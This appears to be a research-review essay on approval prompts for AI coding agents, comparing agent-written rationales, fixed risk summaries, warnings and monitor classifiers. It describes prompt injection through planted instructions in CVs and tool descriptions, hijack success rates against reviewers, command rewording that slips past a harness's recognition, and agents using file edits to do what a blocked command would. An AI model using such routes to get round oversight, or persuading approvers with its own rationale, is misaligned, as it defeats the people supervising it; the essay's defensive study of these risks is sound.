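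The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success at persuading people in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. This may be partly because it is hard to reach people and keep them in a long conversation, two obstacles that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. An agent that needs approval has less trouble reaching its reader, because work stops until the approver answers. But an approver who has stopped reading the agent's explanations won't notice the good or bad arguments in them.

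### Would a warning label help?

An approval prompt could include a reminder such as "The agent wrote this explanation and needs your approval to continue." Research on human advisers gives some reason for caution about this. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from others who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

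In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that when an adviser admitted to having a personal interest in one option, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. An approver probably feels less awkward refusing software than refusing a person, and the vendor could write the label instead of the agent. But if the vendor trained the agent on approvals that people gave with the label in view, training would favour explanations exaggerated enough to overcome the label's effect.

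Experiments with AI give conflicting results on whether disclosure reduces persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on UK policy issues. One version of the disclosure also showed people the chatbot's exact instructions, which a general warning would not do. But in *Just the Facts*, conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by 9.1 points even when the researchers had warned people that the AI would try to persuade them. That reduction was not detectably smaller than the one without a warning. Salvi and colleagues also conclude that transparency did not neutralise persuasion in their shopping experiment.

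A label that reduced trust in every rationale equally wouldn't necessarily improve decisions, because people would become more doubtful of "already merged" whether or not the branches are merged.

### A reviewer that never sees the explanation

A vendor can also hide the agent's explanation from whoever makes the decision. Anthropic does this with the classifier in auto mode so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In the design its engineers described in March 2026, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the results of those calls mainly because files and web pages can contain planted instructions.

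Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The engineers think a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see the user's messages.

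The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's prose. Anthropic added the messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the drop. Anthropic also doesn't report how large the drop was. The test set had only 52 actions. The chosen design missed 17% of them, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewer was also a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can read shell commands fluently, so it loses little when it can't see the agent's description. Many human approvers couldn't interpret the command on their own, so hiding the rationale from them makes sense only if something more reliable replaces it.

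People may judge consent better than a classifier does. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, the user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users who approve their own agent's actions know what they meant, so the words "as you asked" should mislead them less easily. A manager or colleague who approves on the user's behalf can't rely on memory, so the prompt could show them the user's original message, as Hossain and colleagues' prompt does with the user's restriction on the invoice data.

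## How well do fixed risk summaries work?

If a prompt leaves out the agent's rationale, approvers who can't read the command need a substitute. The simplest is a fixed risk summary, such as the earlier warning that deleting a server branch "removes it for everyone who uses the repository" and that work "may be lost".

### What an author can write in advance

A vendor can test this text before anyone relies on it. For example, it could show the text to 400 users and ask whether colleagues who have already copied the branch to their own machines would lose those copies too. They wouldn't, but "removes it for everyone" suggests they would, so some users would probably get this wrong and the vendor could fix the wording. With 400 answers, the vendor would know the share of users who understand it to within about five percentage points. The result would also apply to later prompts, because they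 use the same text. A vendor can test a sample of model-written rationales, but the next one might be much worse.

Fixed text also can't become more reassuring when the agent most needs approval, because the agent has no way to add "nothing is lost".

A fixed risk summary can't help an approver tell a harmful server deletion from a safe one, because the same text appears with both. It can still teach people that server branches are shared and that a loss may be permanent, but most people need to learn that only once.

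Suppose three users make different requests:

| What the user asked for | What the command would delete | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the login branch from the server, it's merged" | One merged branch | Allow |
| "Clean up old branches" | 14 branches, three with work that exists nowhere else | Refuse, or delete only the other 11 |
| "We've cancelled this project, so delete all its feature branches from the server" | The same 14 branches | Allow |

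All three would see the same summary. Its author couldn't know how many branches hold unique work, or that one user had cancelled the project. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their study of software practitioners that permission systems should distinguish the limits on an agent from the user's request. A fixed summary can't take the request into account, because its author writes the summary before the user makes the request.

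The author also has to write "may be lost", because the sentence must be true of every server deletion. When the branch is already merged, the warning is a false alarm, and people who see false alarms learn to skip the text. A vendor could write a separate summary for branches with unmerged work, but the harness would then have to check each branch before choosing which text to show. After that check, it would already have most of the information it needs for a consequence statement.

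Even the general summary appears only if the harness recognises the type of action. The commands `git push origin --delete login` and `git push origin :login` both delete the remote branch `login`, but a harness that looks for the word "delete" would miss the second one. The agent can't change the summary, but it can prevent the summary from appearing, even by accident, by writing the command in a different form.

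### Android's permission screens

The closest large precedent is the screen that Android phones used to show before a user installed an app. It listed the permissions the app's developer had requested, such as reading contacts or using the internet, but Android supplied the wording. Each permission had a short label under a large category heading, and users could tap it for more detail. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users, then observed and interviewed 25 others.

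In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave almost the same figure, even though people often exaggerate how careful they are. Participants installed a coupon app on their own phones without knowing that the researchers were interested in security, and only 4 of 24 looked at the permissions. Another ten knew about the permissions but ignored them, and three of these said they used to look. The remaining ten did not know that the screen listed permissions, although they had to pass through it every time they installed an app. An approval prompt that blocks the agent could also go unread.

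Comprehension was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 (2.6%) got all three right. On average, people answered 21% of the questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong ones. About half the answers (53%) included at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission did but not of its limits.

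Felt and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to the category headings. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". When the researchers asked what this permission allowed, 30 people correctly chose "place phone calls", but 27 wrongly chose "charge purchases to your credit card". One person in the interviews concluded from the heading "Personal information" that the app could read his passwords. Anyone who writes risk summaries for agents faces a similar choice. Broad categories exaggerate what an action can do, but narrow ones quickly become too numerous to learn, as with Android's 134 permissions.

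People also struggled to work out what an app could *not* do. Of 21 participants whose chosen app had no permission to send text messages, 11 thought it could send them. To rule that out, they would have needed to know that Android had a separate permission for texting. Similarly, if a summary warns that a command could delete branches but doesn't mention passwords, an approver can't tell whether the author ruled out the risk of exposing passwords or never thought of it.

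The researchers recommend that warnings describe risks instead of resources. For example, "full Internet access" could become "use your data plan". The new wording is easier to understand but leaves out the risk that the app sends personal information to its developer. The writer of a short summary must choose which risks to mention, and readers may assume the list is complete. The researchers also suggest giving developers space to justify their requests, which would bring back text written by the party that wants approval.

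Five of the 25 participants gave specific details of times they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Two of the five understood permissions very poorly, so a refusal doesn't prove that the approver understood the warning.

These results are old, and Android users have been able to grant permissions individually since version 6.0. The old screen also appeared before people had used the app, when they couldn't see what a permission was for. An approval prompt concerns one action during a task, which should make its text easier to interpret. But context may help less than one would hope, since participants who described the permissions of an app they had recently used got only 39% right on average.

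### A disclaimer, a reminder and an alert

A newer experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested general warnings with AI agents. In the study, 303 people worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing ride prices. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, for example, hidden text in a candidate's CV led the agent to exaggerate the candidate's qualifications.

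Each participant saw one of three warnings. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. A second saw a small reminder next to every response from the agent. A third saw an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The researchers later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual and, if so, what.

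With the disclaimer, 8.6% of people noticed something odd, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The disclaimer failed largely because people didn't see it, as only 24% said they had noticed it. The alert worked better, but still only 25.0% noticed something odd and 17.2% identified the attack.

The alert had two advantages over the disclaimer. It interrupted people, and it appeared only when the output was suspicious. A fixed summary above every server deletion would interrupt people without indicating whether that particular deletion was suspicious. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two advantages, so the jump from 2.7% to 17.2% may overstate what a vendor would gain by moving a general warning into a pop-up. The reminder had neither advantage, yet 20.0% of people who saw it noticed something odd. The difference between that and the alert's 25.0% could be chance.

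Another reason for caution is that the paper describes roughly equal groups of about 100 in its methods but reports groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the warnings would make people suspicious of good work.

How much the alert helped depended on the task:

| Task | What was wrong | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
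|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with web sources | The agent invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | An odd spelling, "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Replying to email | The agent leaked personal information and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
| Comparing rides | The agent added $10 to a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much effort verification takes. A second look at a cover letter is enough to see a strange spelling, but finding the inflated fare requires looking up the competitor's real price. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the maze experiments, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways. The groups were also small. If 60 people saw the alert, only about 20 did each task, and 15% of 20 is three people.

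In the branch deletion case, this suggests that a stronger warning would help most if approvers could easily check which branches hold unique work. The summary "Work may be lost" gives them a reason to check but no quick way to do it.

Warnings can also make people more trusting. Participants who missed the attack often said their trust in AI had increased, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). Some of this trust may have come from working with an agent that seemed to work well, but an approver could easily take a standard warning as a sign that the vendor has the risk under control.

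*APOLLO* (2024) presents a tool that uses a GPT model to detect phishing emails and explain the danger. Its exploratory study offers some evidence that warnings about the specific case work better than fixed ones. Only 58% of participants chose the safest action after reading a hand-written warning, and more did so after reading the model-written ones. The explanations also seemed to help people recognise false alarms, since a weak argument that an email is dangerous can suggest that the email is fine. But the model was judging somebody else's email, whereas an agent explaining its rationale is defending its own action, so the study gives no reason to let the agent write the warnings.

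### Rules about consequences

General statements about risk can also help users decide in advance. Someone who knows that deletions can be permanent could tell an agent never to delete anything, or always to ask first. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

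One group approved every action individually. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose a rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These category names resemble very short fixed risk summaries because they describe a type of consequence in plain language and apply to many tools.

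| What happened to the unrequested actions | Approved each action | Model screened first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total across all participants | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Blocked automatically | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Ran automatically | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Shown to the participant | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| Went ahead in total | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

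The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and model-screened groups was smaller and not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions. People with rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent setting the rules.

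Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision for later. When the assistant asked, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They also sometimes changed their minds. They received 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them.

The approval rate was 66.8% partly because people who strongly opposed a type of action could choose "never" and so wouldn't see a prompt for it. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if they would have refused all 31 actions that their rules blocked, the approval rate would still have been 133 out of 230, or 58%. Recruitment doesn't seem to explain it either. Yan added some people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

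The experiment compares whole permission systems, so it can't show whether a fixed summary is better or worse than other text. All three groups read the same plain description of each action, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". They differed in how many prompts they saw, when they made their decisions and whether they had set rules. Any of these differences could have affected their answers. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, or they may have relaxed because the assistant was asking as instructed. Yan can't tell which, and suggests that future experiments vary the wording and the timing separately.

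The private information category shows how hard it is to decide from a general description. Both actions went beyond what the user had asked, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the user wanted done. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask me first". Choosing to be asked was reasonable, because participants couldn't know what the assistant would later try to read, or why. An approver who reads "work may be lost" without knowing what work has the same difficulty.

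### Who counts as independent?

A fixed risk summary is useful partly because the agent didn't write it. But whoever did write it may also want the action approved. A company that makes a tool wants people to use it, and an agent's vendor loses customers if its warnings scare them away.

Tool makers already write much of the text that describes what agents can do. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a name, a list of inputs and a description from its maker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 of these descriptions with the code they describe and found that 9.93% didn't match. The counts are approximate because a language model did the comparison. The most common problem was claiming functions that the code didn't have. Other descriptions left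 out side effects. In one illustration, a tool described as looking up the weather also saves the user's city, updates a profile and reports the search to an analytics service. The protocol doesn't check descriptions, and the agent normally can't see the code.

Many of the errors are probably careless. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that most MCP servers had at least one flaw in their descriptions, and that developers tend to write descriptions last, after the code. But descriptions can also be malicious. In Li and colleagues' ride comparison, the agent inflated the competitor's fare because the attacker had put that instruction in a tool's description. If a prompt repeated a tool's description, approvers would see text that the agent didn't write, but that text could still be part of an attack.

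An independently written summary doesn't fully solve this, because software still has to select the summary that applies. Yan also built a program that sorts tools into categories of consequences, using only the names, descriptions and inputs that the tool makers supply. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan tested it on ordinary descriptions, so a maker who wanted to avoid a warning could presumably get past it more often. The program didn't affect the participants' experience, because Yan had assigned the categories by hand.

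Agent skills raise the same problem. A skill is a package of instructions, and often scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular kind of work. Its main file, SKILL.md, instructs the agent, but people also read it when they decide whether to install the skill. Zikai Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 of these files for information that would help people understand cybersecurity skills:

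| Information in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs, such as inputs or tools | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| Its limits or scope | 51.4% |
| An example | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Skill authors usually described what a skill needs to run, but in nearly half the files they gave no sign of where it stops working. That is a serious gap for an approver, who mainly needs to know what could go wrong. Wen used keyword searches and didn't check the results by hand, so the percentages are rough. A heading such as "Usage" counted as an example. The percentages also don't measure whether anyone understands the files, since an author could describe a skill's limits in language that most readers wouldn't follow.

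The files may also contain errors. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, checked 575 skills for contradictions, such as instructions that promise a feature the code lacks. They found at least one in 67.4% of skills from the code-sharing site GitHub and 64.4% of those from a curated benchmark. They also ran 49 tasks with three models to see how much the contradictions mattered. The weakest performer, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the error and failed in 30% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 12% and often recovered. A mistake in a skill file therefore doesn't always cause harm. But an agent can recover because it runs the code and sees what happens, while an approver who relies on the file has to decide before the code runs.

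Other people could write or check some of this text better. Shi and colleagues suggest that tool registries should check each description against the tool's code before accepting it. A company's security team could write summaries for the tools its staff use, but it might exaggerate the risks because it gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for finished work. Expert users could also post warnings. In the Android study, 6 of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from user or news reviews, and a warning about a popular skill could similarly reach everyone considering installing it.

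An independent author also needs independent evidence. The Drug Facts Box was useful because its figures came mainly from trial data that a regulator had examined. A box based on the manufacturer's advertisement would have been much less useful. Evidence about the branch deletion is easy to get, because Git's behaviour is public and anyone can test it on a spare repository. For a newly uploaded skill, the only evidence may be its author's description until somebody runs it in a sandbox and records what it does.

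## Which information leads to better approvals?

The most direct way to compare approval prompts is to show people the same agent actions with different information and count their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did this in November 2026 with the prompt they had designed for cases like the invoice workflow. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve proposals, making 960 decisions in total. Twenty used the new prompt, and twenty used each of three plainer ones.

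### Four prompts for the same action

In the invoice case, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent proposes to send report.csv, which it has filled with raw invoice rows. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the proposed action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool, such as the file and the recipient, but both look fine here. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. An approver who read the whole log could see that the agent had selected raw rows and infer that they were in the attachment.

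The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the third, rearranged according to four principles:

- Repeat the user's restriction word for word, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Show the tool, file and recipient that the monitor recorded, not the agent's paraphrase, and check again if any of them change after the approval.
- Combine the proposed step with the earlier steps that matter, in one consequence statement.
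- Link that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show any gaps in the record as gaps.

| What the approver saw | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
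| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the consequence statement, the fullest prompt, refused 37 more of the 120 harmful proposals than people who saw the short description, but only 7 more of the 120 harmless ones, so they weren't just more suspicious of everything. The extra facts account for 27 of the 37 additional refusals of harmful proposals, and the new arrangement accounts for the other 10.

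The evidence for those last ten is weak. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that reorganising the facts prevented any unsafe approvals. The overall drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is much harder to attribute to chance, even with only 20 people per prompt.

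A single statement may also be too short for complicated cases. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement.

The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media. Hossain and colleagues write that the volunteers were "assigned" to a prompt but don't say whether this was random, and they did not preregister their analysis. They also assumed that the consequence statements were correct. They suggest a follow-up study in which some statements are wrong or incomplete, to test whether people would notice. Until someone runs it, nobody knows how often a confident but mistaken statement would mislead approvers.

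### When harm is rare

Half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful. Suppose instead that 1% are, and that people approve harmful and harmless proposals at the same rates as before. In 1,000 requests, 10 would be harmful and 990 harmless:

| | Short description | Consequence statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 5.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 fewer |
| Harmless requests refused | 82.5 | 140.3 | 57.8 more |

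The better prompt therefore prevents about three unsafe approvals but leads to about 58 more refusals of harmless requests, or 19 for each harmful action it stops. It also takes 17 seconds longer to read per request, so the approver would spend 4.7 more hours on the 1,000 requests. If each mistaken refusal adds another minute, stopping one harmful action takes nearly two hours. That is worth doing to prevent a leak of a client's invoices, but not to keep a scratch file from being overwritten.

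The rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly to everyday use. Half the proposals in the experiment were harmful, which gave volunteers good reason to be wary, and even those with the short description refused 8% of the harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all permission prompts. Outside the experiment, people would probably refuse fewer harmless requests but also miss more harmful ones as their attention fades.

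The trade-off between preventing unsafe approvals and adding mistaken refusals improves a great deal if software first picks out the riskier requests. If 10% of the requests that reach the approver are harmful, the consequence statement prevents about 31 unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests and adds about 53 mistaken refusals, or fewer than two per harmful action stopped. A vendor would therefore get more from a detailed prompt by showing it only for the riskier requests.

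### The user's own words

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that supplies the consequence statements, without human participants. It detected 107 of 120 violations. Some were obvious from the proposed step alone, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Others, like the invoice case, were visible only in combination with earlier steps, and the monitor detected 69 of these 80 (86.2%).

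They then removed parts of the monitor to find out what each contributed. When the monitor could no longer compare actions with the user's own restriction, it caught only 30 of those 80 violations (37.5%), and it falsely flagged 15 of 120 harmless actions, up from 5. Without the restriction, the monitor could still detect that an action was sensitive but, like a fixed risk summary, could not detect that this user had forbidden it.

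This result is about software, and people might do better or worse without the restriction. The experiment with volunteers can't separate the effect of the restriction from that of the log, because the third prompt introduced both at once. But repeating the user's instruction takes only one line, and the agent doesn't write it.

The monitor also depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the events, it caught only 51 of the 80. Blocking every action with an incomplete history prevented most harm, but agents finished only 76.7% of their harmless tasks.

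### The comparison nobody has run

None of Hossain and colleagues' four prompts isolated the effect of a model-written rationale. That would have required giving two groups the same prompt and showing only one of them the agent's argument for going ahead. The researchers didn't test a fixed risk summary either. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human approvers to a rationale, a fixed summary or both, so any ranking of the two must rely on indirect evidence.

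The closest evidence comes from a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). One of its simulated approvers decides from the agent's text whenever a prompt includes any. Adding a trusted card with the details of the action protected this approver from attacks only when the agent's explanation was also removed. This result follows almost directly from the approver's definition, so it can't show how many people behave this way. It does show that adding good evidence doesn't help someone who reads only the agent's explanation.

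A real experiment would need to be much larger than the four-prompt one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rationale raises unsafe approvals from 24% to 34%, researchers would need about 320 independent judgements of harmful proposals in each group. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per prompt, and those weren't independent because each person made six.

### Deciding before reading the rationale

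A vendor that wants to keep the rationale could show it only after the approver has looked at the command and its consequences and committed to an answer. The approver can then compare the agent's argument with that answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with photographs of meals. The 199 people in the analysis had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

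| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI's mistake. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, thinking first made little difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%), which suggests that people also rejected a few more of the AI's good suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works best.

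The benefit may not extend to professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this type failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of supporting people who know that an AI is usually right, and also found it difficult to give them meaningful help.

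Answering twice would be tedious for someone who gets sixty prompts a day, but approvers wouldn't often have to. A rationale almost always supports going ahead, so someone who has already decided to allow the action gains little from reading it. The prompt could put the rationale behind a button for people who are inclined to refuse and want to know what the agent was trying to do. It should show any warning from the agent immediately, because warnings are better evidence than reassurances.

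### Using the rationale to find evidence

The agent's text can also be useful to an approver who doesn't believe it. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing the claims a reviewer must establish and attaching something that could disprove each one, such as a test or a sandbox result. It advises reviewers to count an explanation as evidence only if it makes one of those checks possible. It also recommends measuring how often people approve actions without opening the available evidence, which a vendor could easily do by logging clicks.

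For the branch deletion, "already merged" is a claim that Git can test. The harness could recognise the claim, run the test itself and print the result in place of the agent's sentence:

> The agent's reason depends on these branches being merged. Git lists 11 as merged and 3 as not merged.

The harness can then use the rationale to identify which fact to check, and the approver doesn't need to trust the rationale itself. But the agent still chooses which claims to make. If it never mentions that a colleague is using a branch, the harness won't check for that, and approvers could mistake the completed checks for a full review. The harness should therefore run a standard set of checks for each serious type of action, whatever the agent writes.

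### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so asking them to approve a plan may get more of their attention than asking them to approve each command. They also see a plan earlier. If the agent had first written "I will delete all branches on the server whose names start with feature/", the user could have corrected the misunderstanding about "old branches" before the agent prepared any command.

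But the agent writes the plan too, and people can accept a plausible plan too easily. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both, and a control group answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding, though participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds of question may not have helped, and may even have been harmful.

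A harness could display one such question about the branches: "This plan assumes that a branch's name shows whether anyone still needs it. Is that right?" Most programmers would know that the name doesn't show this.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle which commands the agent will later run. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an assistant with users in which the model writes a plan, then turns each step into a specific action as it goes. Users can accept the action, give feedback or specify a different one. If users don't review each action, something else has to check that it stays within the plan. "Tidy up the server" would cover almost anything, so the plan would need to name the branches or set a rule that software can enforce, such as "merged branches only".

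### Asking a second model

A second model could read the agent's rationale and point out its flaws. The approver would then see both the agent's argument and an objection from a model that has no task to finish. The criticism is useful only if it covers what a person would have wanted to know.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that, in reviews of the files that instruct coding agents, even the AI reviewers that wrote substantial comments found less than 4% of the flaws that people had raised. Some of their comments were also wrong. In one NVIDIA project, its authors had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and ignore graphics processors for now, but Codex recommended the opposite on both points. This may be partly because people on a project know about decisions that aren't in the file. Judging an agent's request can depend on the same sort of knowledge.

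A reviewer makes far better decisions when it can see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Caper records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which connections it attempted, then sends a short report to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace and gives the agent the reason.

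They tested it with 102 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as one that migrates a database, ran a tool with harmful code hidden inside. Each task had a twin with the same files, request and command, but a harmless tool:

| What the reviewing model received | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
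| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could limit harm only by also blocking most harmless tasks. Predicted effects didn't solve this because they left the reviewer unsure. A rationale that describes what a command will do is also a prediction, so it would probably leave the reviewer unsure too, even if the agent were sincere.

These tasks suit Caper well because the hidden harm was always deleting or overwriting a file the user needed. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% when nothing reviewed the commands. Caper also can't rehearse an action that affects somebody else's computer. Its sealed copy has no network access, so it would report only that the branch deletion tried to connect to the server. The harness would still have to query Git to learn which branches would be deleted.

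### Letting a model approve most actions

If a reviewing model judges better than a tired person, it could make the decision itself. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides on the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent doing the task found a safer way to continue, so the user had to decide on three requests instead of 720.

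In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved themselves. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions had taken over the agent. If 1% of requests were harmful, the first two rates would mean about one harmful approval and nine mistaken refusals per 1,000 requests. For volunteers with the consequence statement, the figures would be 2.4 and 140. The comparison favors Auto-review because it faced different cases, and users may have approved some of the real requests without reading them. Still, the gap in mistaken refusals is probably too wide to come entirely from the choice of cases.

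OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it doesn't guarantee security. They don't claim it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the messages the agent has shown the user, along with its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifier receives neither the agent's messages nor the tool results.

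An outside test commissioned by Anthropic was less favourable to Codex. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions, and 42 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, compared with 137 when it had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but far fewer than 99% of them. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier, because fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against those models even without it. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

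Reviewing models have the most trouble with vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose limits were not, much like "clean up old branches". The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. The agent sometimes used such edits to do what a blocked or missing command would have done.

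The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block was essentially no evidence that an action was harmful. Anthropic reports far better figures for its own traffic, where the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't see a contradiction, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since their test in April 2026. In later tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, the changes cut the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. But better detection of attacks doesn't necessarily help when a user's request is vague.

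Passing unclear cases to a person can also fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that the screening model passed to them. The approval prompts described each action but didn't explain why the model had passed it on.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence and telling them what is missing. For the branch deletion, software can check in Git which branches hold unique work, but only the user knows which branches they meant. The prompt could read "Did you mean the branches on your computer or the ones on the server?" with a button for each answer. Nobody has tested whether this works better than "Allow" and "Deny", but an approver couldn't answer it by clicking "yes" out of habit.

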